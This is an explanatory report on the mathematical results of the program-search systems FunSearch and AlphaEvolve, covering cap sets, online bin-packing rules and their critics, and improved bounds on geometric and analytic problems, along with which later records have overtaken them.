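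X-evolve also found a 512-vector cap set in three of five runs, compared with FunSearch's four of 140. The comparison isn't quite fair, because X-evolve's prompts included an instruction to look at relationships between an entry and its mirror image, the reflections that people had discovered in FunSearch's 512-vector set. X-evolve's models were also newer than FunSearch's paper, and Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* that any model trained after the paper appeared could have learned the record program from its training data.

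A later version of FunSearch is meant for mathematicians without special hardware or expertise in machine learning. Its developers ran the eight-dimensional problem 56 times, using seven language models, at a cost of between 50 cents and $20 per run. The best result was 448 vectors, which is smaller than the set already published and equal in size to the direct product of the 112-vector set and a four-vector set. Two runs with 50 times the budget did worse, reaching 370 and 349.

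Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) prove in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that direct products of a single cap set never give the best possible lower bound on C. From any cap set A in n dimensions and any whole number r, they construct another with r × |A|^(2r−2) vectors in 2nr dimensions, where |A| is the size of A. Once r exceeds |A|², the new set gives a better bound. For the 2.2203 record, the improvement first appears in the 452nd decimal place. Because every cap set can be improved this way, no program search can output a finite cap set whose direct products reach C exactly.

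In June 2026, Hametner and Tyrrell still gave 2.2203 as the record. Lu's constructive bound from the same year, 2.2292, is higher by 0.0089, nearly four times what FunSearch and X-evolve together had added to Tyrrell's bound.

### Discovery or enumeration?

FunSearch improved one bound for cap sets in eight dimensions and another on the cap set capacity, but the cap set problem remains unsolved. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis calls the results moderately interesting, but he thought the publicity was exaggerated. He quotes a report in Technology Review that Google DeepMind had used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics".

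Davis also argues that FunSearch shows little about a language model's mathematical ability, because the prompt never identifies the problem. This is slightly overstated, because comments in the code stay in the prompt, and one in the published priority function mentions "the cap set". But the prompt omits the greedy algorithm and the scorer, so even a brilliant mathematician would have had little to work with.

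Davis found the discovery of the symmetry most interesting, and almost all the credit for it belongs to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team who had helped to prove the 2.756 upper bound. But Davis expected FunSearch to be among the least promising uses of AI in mathematics. That forecast looks poor now that AlphaEvolve has applied the same basic method to dozens of problems, although AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, tells the model what the problem is.

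Dean and Naibo, two philosophers, argue that FunSearch found its results by brute force. It generated and tested candidates millions of times, using a method that wasn't specific to cap sets. They add that both results suit this kind of search. Finding one cap set of 512 vectors proves that such a set exists, but no single example can prove a statement about every whole number, such as the Goldbach conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

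They are right about the form of the results. "Brute force" is a less helpful description of the search, because the term covers both blind enumeration and a search that learns from its scores. FunSearch's few million programs covered a tiny fraction of the possible sets of vectors. Figures that Davis obtained from the team show how the best run for the (15, 10) set progressed.

| Calls to the language model | Recipes in the best set |
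|---|---|
| 0 | 1,842 |
| 840 | 2,535 |
| 88,548 | 2,928 |
| 1,732,100 | 3,003 |

The first 840 calls produced 60 per cent of the total improvement, while the last 75 recipes took more than 1.6 million calls. Each call built on programs that had already scored well, which blind enumeration wouldn't do.

The logical form of a statement isn't a complete barrier either, because, as Dean and Naibo acknowledge, whether a theorem follows from given axioms can be restated as whether a formal proof exists. The obstacle for FunSearch is that unfinished proofs are hard to score, as described earlier.

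Romera-Paredes and colleagues think so few programs were enough because FunSearch's bias in favour of short programs steers it towards structured solutions. They relate this loosely to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

Davis replies that "Kolmogorov complexity is a red herring". A program of about 40 lines could find the true maximum in any dimension by trying every set of vectors, but it would take impossibly long to run. Dean and Naibo make the same objection. This rules out the argument as stated, because being short can't be enough. A narrower version survives, because FunSearch accepts only programs that finish within a time limit, and the skeleton fixes most of what they do. Among those programs, the short ones may still tend to produce structured solutions.

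There is some evidence that FunSearch favours symmetric sets. Three of five runs found a full-size (12, 7) set without any instruction to look for symmetry, and all three sets were symmetric. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, fewer than 1 per cent of full-size (12, 7) sets are symmetric. If each of the three runs had picked one at random, the chance of getting three symmetric sets would have been less than one in a million.

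It's less clear that short programs are the reason. The language model could have the same effect, since it learned from code written by people, who tend to treat positions in a regular way. Zhai and colleagues dropped the preference for short programs, because the models they used wrote long ones anyway, and still set a new record. But their search already included the symmetry that FunSearch had revealed.

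## Did FunSearch's bin-packing rules beat the human ones?

FunSearch's other main result was a set of rules for packing items into bins. On lists of items like those used in the search, these rules need fewer bins than the two most common human rules. The advantage grows from small on short lists to large on long ones. On other kinds of lists it often disappears, and a simpler rule that people wrote after studying FunSearch's does at least as well.

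### Packing items one at a time

FunSearch's rules are for the online version of bin packing, in which items arrive one by one and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The same problem arises when a computing cluster assigns incoming jobs to machines.

First fit puts each item in the oldest bin with enough room, while best fit puts it in the fullest bin with enough room. If the first bin has 90 units free and the second has 50, first fit puts an item of size 40 in the first bin and best fit puts it in the second. Both rules open a new bin only when the item fits in no existing bin. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with these two rules because they are the most common in practice. Other rules have strong worst-case guarantees but often do badly on ordinary lists.

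Suppose each bin holds 150 units and five items arrive, with sizes 80, 51, 70, 60 and 39. First fit and best fit place these items in the same bins, but FunSearch's rule places them differently.

| Item | First fit and best fit | Space left in that bin | FunSearch's rule | Space left in that bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | bin 1 | 70 | bin 1 | 70 |
| 51 | bin 1 | 19 | bin 2 | 99 |
| 70 | bin 2 | 80 | bin 1 | 0 |
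| 60 | bin 2 | 20 | bin 2 | 39 |
| 39 | bin 3 | 111 | bin 2 | 0 |

The items add up to 300 units, so no method could use fewer than two bins. FunSearch's rule uses two and the others use three. The difference comes from the item of size 51, which would have left a gap of 19 units in the first bin. But if the list had ended after that item, FunSearch's rule would have used two bins and the others only one.

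Dividing the total size of the items by the bin capacity gives a simple lower bound on the number of bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use a sharper bound, called L2, that also accounts for large items that can't share a bin. For example, three items of size 80 total only 240 units but need three bins. The score is the number of bins used beyond the L2 bound, as a percentage of that bound, so using three bins when the bound is two gives a score of 50%. Some excess may be unavoidable, because even someone who saw the whole list in advance could not always reach the bound.

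### How the evolved rule chooses a bin

For bin packing, the priority function ranks the bins using the new item's size and the free space in every bin. The skeleton then puts the item in the highest-ranked bin. The search started from the best-fit rule. For bins of 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units, the best function it found depends only on how much space the item would leave in the bin.

| Space left after adding the item | Priority |
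|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Ties go to the oldest bin. An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units in it, so the empty bin's priority is 0.99. The rule therefore never chooses a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) point out in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that ten of the function's 25 lines have no effect as a result. In practice, the rule puts an item in a bin that would have at most 7 units left, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the oldest bin that would have at least 22 units left.

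This works because no item is smaller than 20 units, so a gap of 19 can never be used. Best fit often leaves gaps of 18 or 19. Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw the same strategy in several of the evolved rules, which fill a bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise leave room for later items.

### The published scores

The search scored candidate programs on 20 random lists of 120 items each. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then used 20 longer lists to choose one of the resulting rules, and tested it on OR1 to OR4, four sets of lists from the public OR-Library collection.

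A separate search used bins of 100 units and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the sizes in many real scheduling problems. Most sizes were near the middle of the range, and few were very small or very large. Its training set had five lists of 5,000 items.

| Test set | Lists | Items per list | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 20 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
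| OR2 | 20 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 20 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 20 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5 | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 5 | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 1 | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On OR1, FunSearch's rule uses about five fewer bins than best fit across all 20 lists combined. On OR4, it uses about ten fewer per list. The Weibull list of 100,000 items needs roughly 40,000 bins. Best fit exceeds the lower bound by about 1,500 bins, and FunSearch's rule by about 12. This result is the most striking, but it comes from a single list.

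The advantage grows with the length of the list because the rule keeps bins open for later items that may fit more tightly. Some of these bins are still half empty when the list ends, but they matter less when there are thousands of others. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit does better on average on lists of fewer than 90 items with sizes from 20 to 100.

FunSearch found good packing rules far more reliably than it found large cap sets. All ten of its runs on Weibull lists beat both first fit and best fit, with an average excess of 0.44% on lists of 10,000 items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because the rule had to work on lists longer than those in the training set.

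Other groups have obtained similar gains. Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, tested their own version of FunSearch on bin packing before using it for their main problem. They followed the original training procedure but used a newer and fairly small language model from DeepSeek. Their rule had an excess of 5.30% on OR1, the same as FunSearch's, and 4.92%, 4.20% and 3.92% on OR2, OR3 and OR4. It beat best fit on every set, but on OR4 its improvement over best fit was only about 40% of FunSearch's.

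A second rule from FunSearch scored much like theirs when Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran it on the same sets, with an excess of 5.20% on OR1 and 3.84% on OR4. Beating best fit on these sets therefore seems easy to repeat, but the rule in the published table may be unusually good.

The search also now needs far fewer calls to a language model. *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, used only about 200. It matched FunSearch's result for uniformly distributed sizes and reduced the excess on Weibull lists from 0.68% to 0.55%.

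### What an average can show

The scorer's check that a cap set has 512 vectors is a proof, whereas a bin-packing score is, as Davis points out, an average over a collection of lists. Anyone can verify the score by running the rule on those lists and counting the bins. Since the search did not use the test lists, the average is also good evidence about new lists from the same distribution. It is no evidence about lists from a different distribution, and it gives no limit on how badly the rule can do.

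FunSearch's rule for items of 20 to 100 units can do much worse than best fit, for example on a list of 300 items that all have size 45. Best fit puts three items in each bin, leaving 15 units free, and uses 100 bins. FunSearch's rule never leaves 15 units free when it can open a new bin, so it puts only two items in each and uses 150 bins. Size 45 is well within the range in the training lists, but random sampling would almost never produce 300 identical items in a row, so a test on random lists would not reveal the problem. An order for 300 identical boxes would not be unusual in a warehouse.

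Mathematicians have proved that, for any list, best fit never uses more than 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many possible lists.

The bin-packing score measures the right thing, with some sampling error, if the goal is to pack long lists of items whose sizes are drawn at random from a known distribution. But it measures only a small part of what matters if the goal is a better general rule for online bin packing.

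### Tests on other kinds of list

Sim and colleagues tested how well the evolved rules work more generally by comparing five human rules with five evolved ones, three from FunSearch and two from a later system called Evolution of Heuristics. They used 6,064 lists from 12 collections, with a wide range of capacities and item sizes. Many of the lists came from research on the offline problem, where the packer sees all items in advance, so the researchers shuffled the items first.

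Best fit came first overall. FunSearch's main rule for the OR-Library lists came second and was close to best fit on most collections, but it was not the sole winner on any. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every collection, even one whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution with different parameters. On average, it used 113.21% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for best fit.

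The researchers also searched for lists of items sized 20 to 100 on which one particular rule beats all the others, then checked how each rule did on the lists where another rule won. FunSearch's two rules for this range came within 1% of the winner on 20% and 28% of those lists, and best fit on 12%. On the 12 independent collections, best fit came within 1% of the winner 40% of the time, and FunSearch's rules 30% and 27% of the time. FunSearch's rules thus worked well on unusual lists as long as the item sizes stayed in the range the rules were evolved for.

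*HiFo-Prompt* (2025) varied the bin capacity and the number of items on Weibull lists. Its evolved rule beat FunSearch's in every combination except 10,000 items with a capacity of 100, the capacity FunSearch had used in training.

These results don't contradict the original ones, because Romera-Paredes and colleagues showed that their rules still work on longer lists but didn't show that they work for every distribution of sizes. Somebody with different items could run FunSearch again, but best fit needs no search. Sim and colleagues argue that the resources a new search takes should count against a rule that works on only one kind of list.

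They also suggest that no amount of tuning could make the evolved rules work more widely, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They tuned the numbers in each rule using lists from its original training distribution, which gives little idea of what would happen if somebody tuned them for a different distribution.

### A simpler rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez adjusted a rule in this way after working out what FunSearch's rules do. For items of 20 to 100 units, they replaced the long priority function with a short rule that uses best fit among the bins that would have less than 7 units left, and otherwise first fit among those that would have more than 21. On 1,000 lists of 500 items, the two versions used the same number of bins for 68.8% of the lists and never differed by more than one bin.

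FunSearch's Weibull rule was much harder to understand. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it calculates

    f = (b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

where c is the free space in the emptiest bin. It changes the sign of f unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's number the number of the bin before it in the list, so the choice of a bin depends partly on how full its neighbour is.

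Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the effect of this last step from the code, so they compared the rule's choices with those of worst fit, which puts each item in the emptiest bin already in use. They found that FunSearch's rule works roughly like this: if an item fills a bin exactly, it goes there. Otherwise it goes into the emptiest bin in use, provided that this would leave more than about 20 units free (a number that does not appear in the code). If it would not, the item goes into a new bin.

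Both rules thus follow much the same strategy, which Herrmann and Pallez turned into a family of rules with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, choose among the bins that would have at least b units left, using first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the best for each distribution, which took a few minutes on a laptop.

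| Item sizes | a | b | Rule in step 2 | Fewer bins than FunSearch's rule | Fewer bins than best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | 5 | 24 | first fit | 0.71% | 2.71% |
| Weibull | 1 | 21 | worst fit | 0.12% | 3.39% |

With new thresholds, the family also beat FunSearch's rules on several other uniform and Weibull distributions. The comparison favours the simpler rule, because Herrmann and Pallez adjusted it for each distribution but left FunSearch's rules unchanged. Still, it shows that the strategy can work on new distributions if someone changes the two thresholds. The strategy is still meant for long lists with few small items, and with the thresholds in the first row of the table, it would also use 150 bins for the 300 items of size 45.

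### Was it a mathematical discovery?

Herrmann and Pallez accept that FunSearch's rules beat best fit on the lists in question, and that generating such rules without expert knowledge is useful. They object to the word "discoveries" in the FunSearch paper's title, at least for bin packing.

Herrmann and Pallez argue in part that FunSearch had no serious human competition. They found no earlier research on online packing with these item-size distributions, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as well studied. Earlier work on known distributions dealt almost entirely with uniform sizes starting at zero, where small items are common and can fill small gaps. The two human rules, first fit and best fit, do not use the distribution, whereas FunSearch fitted its rules to it. Davis also could not establish whether the two human rules were the best available. FunSearch was not the first automated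 method to beat best fit either, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite earlier evolved rules that did so by keeping a memory of past items.

Herrmann and Pallez also deny that the programs offer much insight. They ask whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit. A reader clearly could not have predicted this for the Weibull rule, which Herrmann and Pallez had to study as if it were a black box. Their objection is weaker for the OR-Library rule, because Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already explained in plain words what it does and why it avoids small gaps. Herrmann and Pallez's own rule is a more precise version of that explanation.

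They concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them, and that their study resembles the collaboration FunSearch's designers had in mind, in which FunSearch suggests a solution and people examine and refine it. They call this informed exploration and deny that it reflects any real insight on FunSearch's part. But best fit has been a standard rule for decades, and they found no rule of this kind for these distributions published before FunSearch. They suspect that nobody had considered the problem important enough, or that somebody had solved it and thought the answer too simple to publish. If so, researchers had lacked a reason to look for such a rule, and FunSearch's scores gave them one.

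FunSearch's developers still present bin packing as a success. Google DeepMind (2023) used it to demonstrate the system's practical usefulness, and Fawzi lists it as an application in his June 2026 slides without discussing the criticisms. The published tests used simulated lists of items, so the benefit for a warehouse or a computing cluster depends on how closely its items resemble the simulated ones.

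## Which bounds did AlphaEvolve improve, and do the records still stand?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that it had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues described 67 problems in detail, including those where AlphaEvolve did badly. They gave no percentages, but AlphaEvolve improved at least one earlier value in roughly a third of the 67, counting standard baselines as well as records.

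These shares are a poor guide to how AlphaEvolve would do on a new problem, because the problems vary so much. Some are famous conjectures, while others have known answers and served only as tests. In one of these tests, on the Hausdorff–Young inequality, AlphaEvolve produced the right function almost at once, apparently because the language model recognized the problem.

A tally also depends on which earlier value counts as the record. One improvement announced in May 2025 concerned an uncertainty principle, which limits how close to zero the last sign changes of a function and its Fourier transform (the same function expressed as a mixture of waves) can both be. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that the upper bound fell from 0.3523 to 0.3521. But Georgiev and colleagues cite a previous paper with a bound of 0.32831, and newer unpublished work lowers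 it to 0.3102. In later runs with a different family of functions, AlphaEvolve reached 0.3216, which beats the previous paper but not the unpublished work.

### Spheres, hexagons and sofas

The kissing number in n dimensions is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. The exact value in 11 dimensions is unknown. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593, and the best known upper bound is 868.

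The researchers asked for 593 sphere centres, each at distance 2 from the origin. Whenever two centres were less than 2 apart, the scorer added the shortfall to a penalty, and the search tried to bring the total down to zero. The researchers used this penalty because a count of spheres would not show how close an arrangement of 593 came to working. The search stopped at a tiny positive total, and a separate argument then turned the near-solution into an exact arrangement.

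By September 2026, the lower bound was 604, as Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, so AlphaEvolve's arrangement was at least 11 spheres short of the maximum. The new bound came from EinsteinArena, where AI agents submit solutions and build on one another's results. Yang and colleagues used another system, Qiushi Engine, to raise the lower bounds in 19 higher dimensions. In 25 dimensions, it shifted a layer of 552 spheres as a unit, which made room for one more sphere and brought the total to 197,580.

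AlphaEvolve also improved several records for packing shapes and placing points.

| Problem | Quantity | Earlier value | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 unit hexagons in a hexagon | side of the outer hexagon (smaller is better) | 3.943 | 3.931 |
| 12 unit hexagons in a hexagon | side of the outer hexagon (smaller is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 |
| 11 unit cubes in a cube | side of the outer cube (smaller is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
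| 11 points in an equilateral triangle of area 1 | area of the smallest triangle they form (larger is better) | 0.036 | 0.0365 |
| 16 points in the plane | squared ratio of longest to shortest distance (smaller is better) | 12.890 | 12.88927 |
| Sofa in a three-dimensional corridor | volume (larger is better) | 1.770 | at least 1.81 |

For the hexagons and cubes, the scorer added a penalty for overlaps to the size of the container, large enough that the search could not gain by letting two shapes overlap slightly. Johann Schellhorn later analysed and refined both hexagon packings, and noticed that AlphaEvolve had not made its final arrangement completely symmetric. Georgiev and colleagues take this as a warning that AlphaEvolve can miss ideas that seem obvious to people. They expect someone could also improve the cube packing slightly by hand.

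The problem with 11 points in a triangle is a version of the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Eleven points form 165 triangles, and the score is the area of the smallest. AlphaEvolve also improved the records for 13 and 14 points in a convex region whose shape it could choose, but it beat none of the records for points in a square.

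Some of these gains are tiny. The improvement for 16 points in the plane is less than one part in ten thousand. Another problem is to maximize the total radius of 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square. AlphaEvolve's published value was 2.635, and *GigaEvo* reports 2.636. Part of that difference may be rounding, since Georgiev and colleagues had published a simplified construction with shortened decimals, just precise enough to beat the old record in the third decimal place. Other researchers refined it, and a brief new AlphaEvolve run then beat their results. Further progress on this problem depends largely on how much computing power someone is willing to use.

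A bigger result concerns a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem. The classic problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. In the three-dimensional version, the corridor turns twice, the second time in a plane perpendicular to the first. AlphaEvolve proposed a path through the corridor, made of small shifts and rotations. The scorer then started with a shape that filled the corridor and removed every point that would leave the corridor along the way, so the remaining shape was certain to fit even if the path was poor.

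The best earlier candidate sofa had an estimated volume of 1.770. AlphaEvolve's sofa has an estimated volume of 1.84 and a proven volume of at least 1.81. The flat version of the problem is a check on the method, because mathematicians know the largest possible area, about 2.2195. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 per cent of it.

### Sets of points and whole numbers

Some of AlphaEvolve's largest gains in combinatorics were results that people had already looked for. One problem asks for as many points as possible on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, counting three equally spaced points on a line as a triangle. An earlier AI method, PatternBoost, had found 110 points on the 64 by 64 grid. Its designers suspected that 112 were possible, because the best known sets had 28 points on the 16 by 16 grid and 56 on the 32 by 32 grid, but they searched for months without success.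 AlphaEvolve found 112 points in a few days, after the researchers described the symmetry they expected. It also raised the record on the 100 by 100 grid from 160 to 164.

The coordinates are whole numbers, so anyone can check the 112 points exactly by going through all 227,920 triples. Solutions to a three-dimensional problem, which asks for as many points as possible in a cubic grid with no five on a common sphere or plane, can also be checked exactly. AlphaEvolve found one more point than PatternBoost on each of four grids, raising the records for sides 7, 8, 9 and 10 to 21, 23, 26 and 28 points. Although PatternBoost's search had run on faster hardware, Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve did better because it tried thousands of unusual local search methods until one suited the problem.

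A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 6, since 1 = 1 − 0, 2 = 6 − 4, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 6 − 1 and 6 = 6 − 0. Mathematicians measure efficiency by squaring the size of the set and dividing by n, which here gives 16/6, or about 2.667. A set of k numbers has only k(k − 1)/2 positive differences, so this ratio is always above 2, and the best proven lower bound is about 2.434.

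The previous record was a set of 128 numbers for n = 6,166, with a ratio of 2.6571, only slightly lower than that of the four numbers above. AlphaEvolve reduced the ratio to 2.6390, but only after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets.

A related problem compares sums with differences. Suppose A and B are large sets of whole numbers, and adding each member of B to each member of A gives only a constant multiple of |A| distinct sums, where |A| is the size of A. How many distinct differences can there be? The record is the largest exponent θ for which somebody has shown that the number of differences can grow like |A| to the power θ. A theorem from 2007 turns any suitable finite set U of non-negative whole numbers into such a bound:

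    θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max(U) + 1)

Here U − U is the set of all differences between members of U, and U + U is the set of all their sums. The set {0, 1, 3} has seven differences, from −3 to 3, and six sums: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The bound is therefore 1 + log(7/6)/log(7), or about 1.079. Sets often have more differences than sums, because a + b equals b + a, while a − b usually differs from b − a. The bound is higher when this imbalance is large and the largest number in the set is small.

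The scorer computed this formula. AlphaEvolve first found a set of 2,003 numbers that raised the record from 1.14465 to 1.1479, and then a set of 54,265 numbers that raised it to 1.1584. According to Georgiev and colleagues, two papers soon raised it further, to 1.173050 and then 1.173077, using methods closer to the original human construction. Together, the two papers raised the record by slightly more than AlphaEvolve had.

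Damek Davis, Paata Ivanisvili and Terence Tao (2026) keep a public list of such records, *A curated collection of optimization constants*. In late June 2026, it listed 1.1740744 as the best lower bound on the exponent, which S. Griego had reached in May. The best upper bound is 4/3, but no set U can take the formula beyond 1.25, so finding better sets can't settle the question if the true exponent is above 1.25.

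Griego also holds the record on a similar problem, on which AlphaEvolve had made more progress. It concerns collections of pairs (a, b) for which each of the expressions a, b, a + b and a + 2b takes at most N different values. The question is how many different values a − b can take, again measured as a power of N. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the exponent from 1.61226 to 1.668, and Griego's record is 1.67473. The upper bound is 1.75, so AlphaEvolve closed about 40 per cent of the gap, far more than in most of the other problems.

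Later work showed how close AlphaEvolve came to the optimum on one problem. The task is to write N! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N) as a product of N factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. For example, 6! = 720 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5, so the smallest factor can be 2. Georgiev and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a program by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland for values of N from 80 to 600, and list 20 cases where AlphaEvolve did better. Other researchers then computed the exact answers. AlphaEvolve's smallest factor was optimal in ten of the 20 cases and too low by one to three in the others.

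### Autocorrelation constants

In analysis, AlphaEvolve worked mainly with step functions, which are constant on intervals of equal length. In the first autocorrelation inequality, the problem described at the start, the aim is to make the peak of a function's convolution with itself small relative to the square of the function's area. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5053 in May 2025 and to 1.5032 in November. Damek Davis then tried a range of other optimization methods and could not improve on this.

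Other AI systems have since lowered the upper bound further. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) refined AlphaEvolve's function to reach about 1.50314. In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reported 1.50286, using a new function with 30,000 steps. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) credits Together AI with 1.502862, the same value to five decimal places. The proven lower bound is still about 1.28, so AlphaEvolve and the later searches have together closed only 3 per cent of the gap that existed before AlphaEvolve.

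The second autocorrelation inequality asks how flat the convolution of a non-negative function with itself can be. Let g be this convolution. The quantity to maximize is

    (area under g²) / (area under g × peak of g)

This ratio can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if g has the same height wherever it is not zero. If the original function is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, g is a triangle with base 2 and height 1. The area under g is 1 and the area under g² is 2/3, so the ratio is 2/3. A better function has to make g rise and fall steeply at the ends and stay nearly level in between.

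AlphaEvolve's first record on this problem, 0.8962, was lower than a then-unpublished result. Boyer and Li (2025), in *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality*, had reached 0.901564 in November 2024, before they knew about AlphaEvolve's result. They used standard gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the step heights in the direction that improves the ratio fastest.

*Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality* (Jaech and Joseph, 2025) raised the bound to 0.926529 and then to 0.94136 by using finer steps. After seeing Boyer and Li's result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also produced gradient methods, combined them with other techniques and reached 0.961. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) raised the bound to 0.96258 using a human-edited evolved program that started from AlphaEvolve's function.

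| Date | Source | Steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2025 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa | 20 | 0.88922 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 50 | 0.8962 |
| June 2025 | Boyer and Li | 575 | 0.901564 |
| August 2025 | Jaech and Joseph | 2,399 | 0.926529 |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 50,000 | 0.961 |
| February 2026 | *ImprovEvolve* | up to 1.6 million | 0.96258 |

Each new record used more steps than the one before. A function with 50 steps can be copied exactly with 50,000, so a search with more steps can do at least as well if the optimizer can handle that many numbers. The table therefore does not show which method would do best with the same number of steps. But more steps alone are not enough. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which beat AlphaEvolve on the first inequality, reached only 0.959 on this one.

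A third problem allows the function to take negative values. AlphaEvolve appeared to lower an upper bound from 1.4581 to 1.4557, but the published record depends on how one reads the inequality. *ThetaEvolve* points out that the stated inequality concerned the largest absolute value of the convolution, whereas the scorer took the absolute value of its maximum. If the convolution has a maximum of 1.4 and a minimum of −3, its largest absolute value is 3, but the scorer would use 1.4.

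Both AlphaEvolve's function and the older one score much worse than their published values when evaluated with the formula in the stated inequality. Georgiev and colleagues treat the two versions as separate problems. They keep 1.4557 for the version the scorer measured and report an improvement from 1.4993 to 1.4688 for the version that uses the largest absolute value.

### Erdős's minimum overlap problem

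In the minimum overlap problem, the whole numbers from 1 to 2n are divided into two sets of n, and each number in the second set is subtracted from each number in the first. The aim is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. For n = 2, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice. The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} are better because they give −2, −1, 1 and 2 once each.

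As n grows, the smallest achievable maximum, divided by n, approaches a constant. A step function can describe a division into two sets, where each step's height is the proportion of numbers in that part of the range that go into the first set. Haugland's *The minimum overlap problem* lists record step functions that lower the upper bound on this constant to 0.4 with three steps, 0.38243 with ten and 0.380927 with 51. AlphaEvolve lowered the last of these bounds to 0.380924.

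*Learning to Discover at Test Time* reached 0.380876, and by late June 2026 the record in Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao's list was 0.380868. These improvements are tiny, but so is the gap to the lower bound, which a 2022 proof had set at 0.379005. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* has since raised the lower bound to 0.37912, closing about twice as much of the gap as all the new step functions since 2016 combined.

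### Who holds the records now

By 2026, someone had overtaken AlphaEvolve on all six of the following problems.

| Problem | Better if | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later record | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 604 | EinsteinArena |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1740744 | Griego |
| Differences with four restricted expressions | higher | 1.61226 | 1.668 | 1.67473 | Griego |
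| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.502862 | Together AI |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 0.96258 | *ImprovEvolve* |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 | a submission of April 2026 |

*ThetaEvolve* and *ImprovEvolve* both reached their records by starting from AlphaEvolve's functions and improving them. For sums and differences, people instead returned to ideas from 2007 and did better than AlphaEvolve's set.

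New records probably came quickly because some of these problems had received little attention. The sums-and-differences bound had stood since 2007, and two better bounds followed AlphaEvolve's within months. Publicity also gave people, including developers of rival systems, a reason to try. Georgiev and colleagues wrote that better prompts, more specialized methods or traditional numerical work would probably improve their results further.

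Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao check submissions to their list of records for plausibility but don't certify them, and they mark the least verified bounds with an asterisk. The list can also lag behind the literature. In June 2026, it still gave FunSearch's 2.2202 for the growth constant of cap sets, although X-evolve had already reached 2.2203.

### Where AlphaEvolve fell short

AlphaEvolve's clearest failure was on the Erdős discrepancy problem. The task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any step d, the running sum of the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. The alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on fails at the sixth term, because the terms in positions 2, 4 and 6 are all −1 and add up to −3.

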